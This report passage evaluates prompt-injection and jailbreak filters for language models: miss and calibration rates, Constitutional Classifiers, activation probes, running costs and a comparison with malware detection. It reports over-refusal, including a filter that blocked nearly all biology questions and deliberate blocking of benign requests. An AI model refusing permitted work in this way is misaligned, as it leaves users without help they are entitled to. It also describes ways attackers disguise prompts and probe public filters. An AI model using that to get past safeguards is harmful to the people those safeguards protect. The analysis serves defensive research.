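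Changing the cut-off didn't solve the problem, because no cut-off gave any of the three trained filters both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts. In one training run of the best filter, 32% of a larger set of harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so these were not borderline cases. Adding harmless security prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. A team would probably get better results by labeling harmless prompts from its own users. The attackers in this test also did not adapt to the filters.

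### When the score is wrong

Some applications treat a low score from a filter as evidence that a prompt is safe. Biswas tested how reliable such scores are when the type of attack changes, using ProtectAI's public filter and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard. Each filter's cut-off allowed 1% false positives on ordinary prompts and then stayed fixed. In the table, a hijack is an instruction inside a document that makes the model perform a different task.

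| Filter | Missed, ordinary injections | Missed, jailbreaks | Missed, hijacks | False positives, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 54.8% | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

Across all the tests, including one on harmful content in documents, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the filters gave the attacks they missed an estimated probability of about 1% or less of being attacks. Biswas emphasises how certain the filters were, but these low estimates follow largely from the cut-offs, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. Even at the highest cut-off, a filter misses only attacks with an estimated probability below 2.8%.

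The results on calibration are more informative. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the prompts to which it gives a 10% probability are attacks. The usual error measure sorts prompts into groups by score:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\,p_b - a_b\,\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of prompts in group b, N is the total, p_b is the average estimated probability of an attack and a_b is the actual share of attacks. Suppose 60 of 838 documents contain attacks and a filter gives every document an attack probability of zero. It misses every attack, yet its calibration error is only 60/838, or 0.07, because its estimate is correct for all the benign documents.

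Biswas found nearly this pattern in a test with the same numbers of documents. The larger Prompt-Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. It still caught 78% of the attacks because its cut-off was extremely low. Its scores were useless as probabilities, but many attacks still scored higher than benign documents.

This distinction affects how much work a repair takes. A general language model that Biswas used as a filter missed 80.5% of hijacks, but its AUC was 0.91, so a new cut-off could catch many of them. Setting it would require benign documents from the new setting but no retraining. ProtectAI's AUC on the same attacks was 0.42, worse than guessing, so a new cut-off wouldn't help.

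### Training data from a written policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reduces labelling by starting from a written policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. The developers write a list of permitted and restricted subjects, which they call a constitution. It might allow school chemistry but restrict the production of dangerous chemicals.
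2. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each subject.
3. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add a large stock of harmless text and train the filters on the mixture.

Nobody has to label each example, because the label comes from the subject the language model was told to write about. To cover a new threat, the developers change the policy and generate new data. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreaks not used in training when it had filters, compared with 14% without filters. Anthropic says it can respond to a newly discovered jailbreak by generating similar ones and training a new filter on them.

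A policy still takes time to write. Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company fixed this over several weeks. Staff rewrote the policy to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data, and retrained and tested the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the other model fell by about 85%.

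The rules also changed, so that figure doesn't mean the filter became 85% more accurate. Anthropic says the new version still generally blocks harmful and risky research requests, but gives no detection rates from before and after the update. So the public can't tell whether the change let more dangerous requests through.

### Running costs and refused requests

Sharma and colleagues' filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A service that spends $1 million a month on computing would pay an extra $237,000, far more than the labelling bills in the malware studies. The filters also raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

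*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both costs. A probe checks every exchange, which takes little extra computation because the probe uses numbers the model has already computed. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger filter, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block the user. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

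It also used less than a fortieth as much computing as a single large filter that reads whole exchanges. That large filter used about 50% more computing than the 2025 type of system, so the new system might add around 1% to the computing needed to run the model. This is a rough estimate, because the filters in the two studies protected different models.

A probe reads one model's internal numbers, so a developer who replaces the model has to train the probe again. A filter that reads only text doesn't have this problem. Probes on different models also performed very differently in Fomin's tests. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

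A probe can also need a lot of labelled data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million labelled pieces of text from automated attacks and outside suppliers. With cut-offs meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The probe slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6% but needed an extra graphics card.

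Text filters can have low running costs too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes a case study in which the main filter cost 1.7 cents per 1,000 queries. Adding a second model to check its decisions raised the total to 24 cents. At ten million queries a month, the bill would rise from $170 to $2,400. The second model flagged only one of 50 adversarial prompts, so the case study supports the cost estimate but doesn't show that the extra protection is worth the money.

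Developers can also choose to refuse more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably benign, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users may see more false positives as Anthropic refines its filters against new threats. An update that works as intended can therefore still make a filter worse for ordinary users.

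In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges users for requests that its filters block before the model answers. It says these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to another model.

### How prompts compare with programs and traffic

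| | Malware | Network traffic | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | About six minutes of an analyst's time per file, or weeks of waiting for reliable antivirus verdicts | Attacks are rare, but one identified attack can label many flows | A language model can write labelled examples, but people must write the policy and judge unclear cases |
| Speed of change | Windows F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year, and Android detectors aged faster | F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.687 in a month at one provider | Miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months |
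| Limits on disguise | The program must still run | Packets must arrive and their features must be consistent | The model must still understand the request |

Prompts are probably the cheapest of the three to label. The speeds are harder to compare, because the studies used different measures and the only long record of jailbreaks dates from 2023. A prompt filter also has less room for error. A rise in the miss rate to 5.5% would be a minor problem for many malware detectors, but any number of people can reuse a single working jailbreak template for any number of requests.

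Attackers have the most freedom with text, since the same request can work on a model in many wordings and languages. Hardening also protected Dyrmishi and colleagues' text models much less than their malware detectors. Those text models classified reviews, tweets and news, so prompt filters may do better or worse.

However, disguising a prompt can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two heavily disguised styles of prompt. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one style and to 49% with the other. This limits how heavily an attacker who needs a correct and detailed answer can disguise a request, but the difference between the two results suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others.

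The developer of a hosted chatbot has one advantage over an antivirus company because the filter runs on the developer's own servers. An update protects every user at once, and the developer can watch for repeated attempts to get past the filter. Anthropic combines its filters with access controls and later review of conversations for this reason. However, anyone can download the public filters that Biswas tested and try prompts against them in private, much as malware authors test files against antivirus products.
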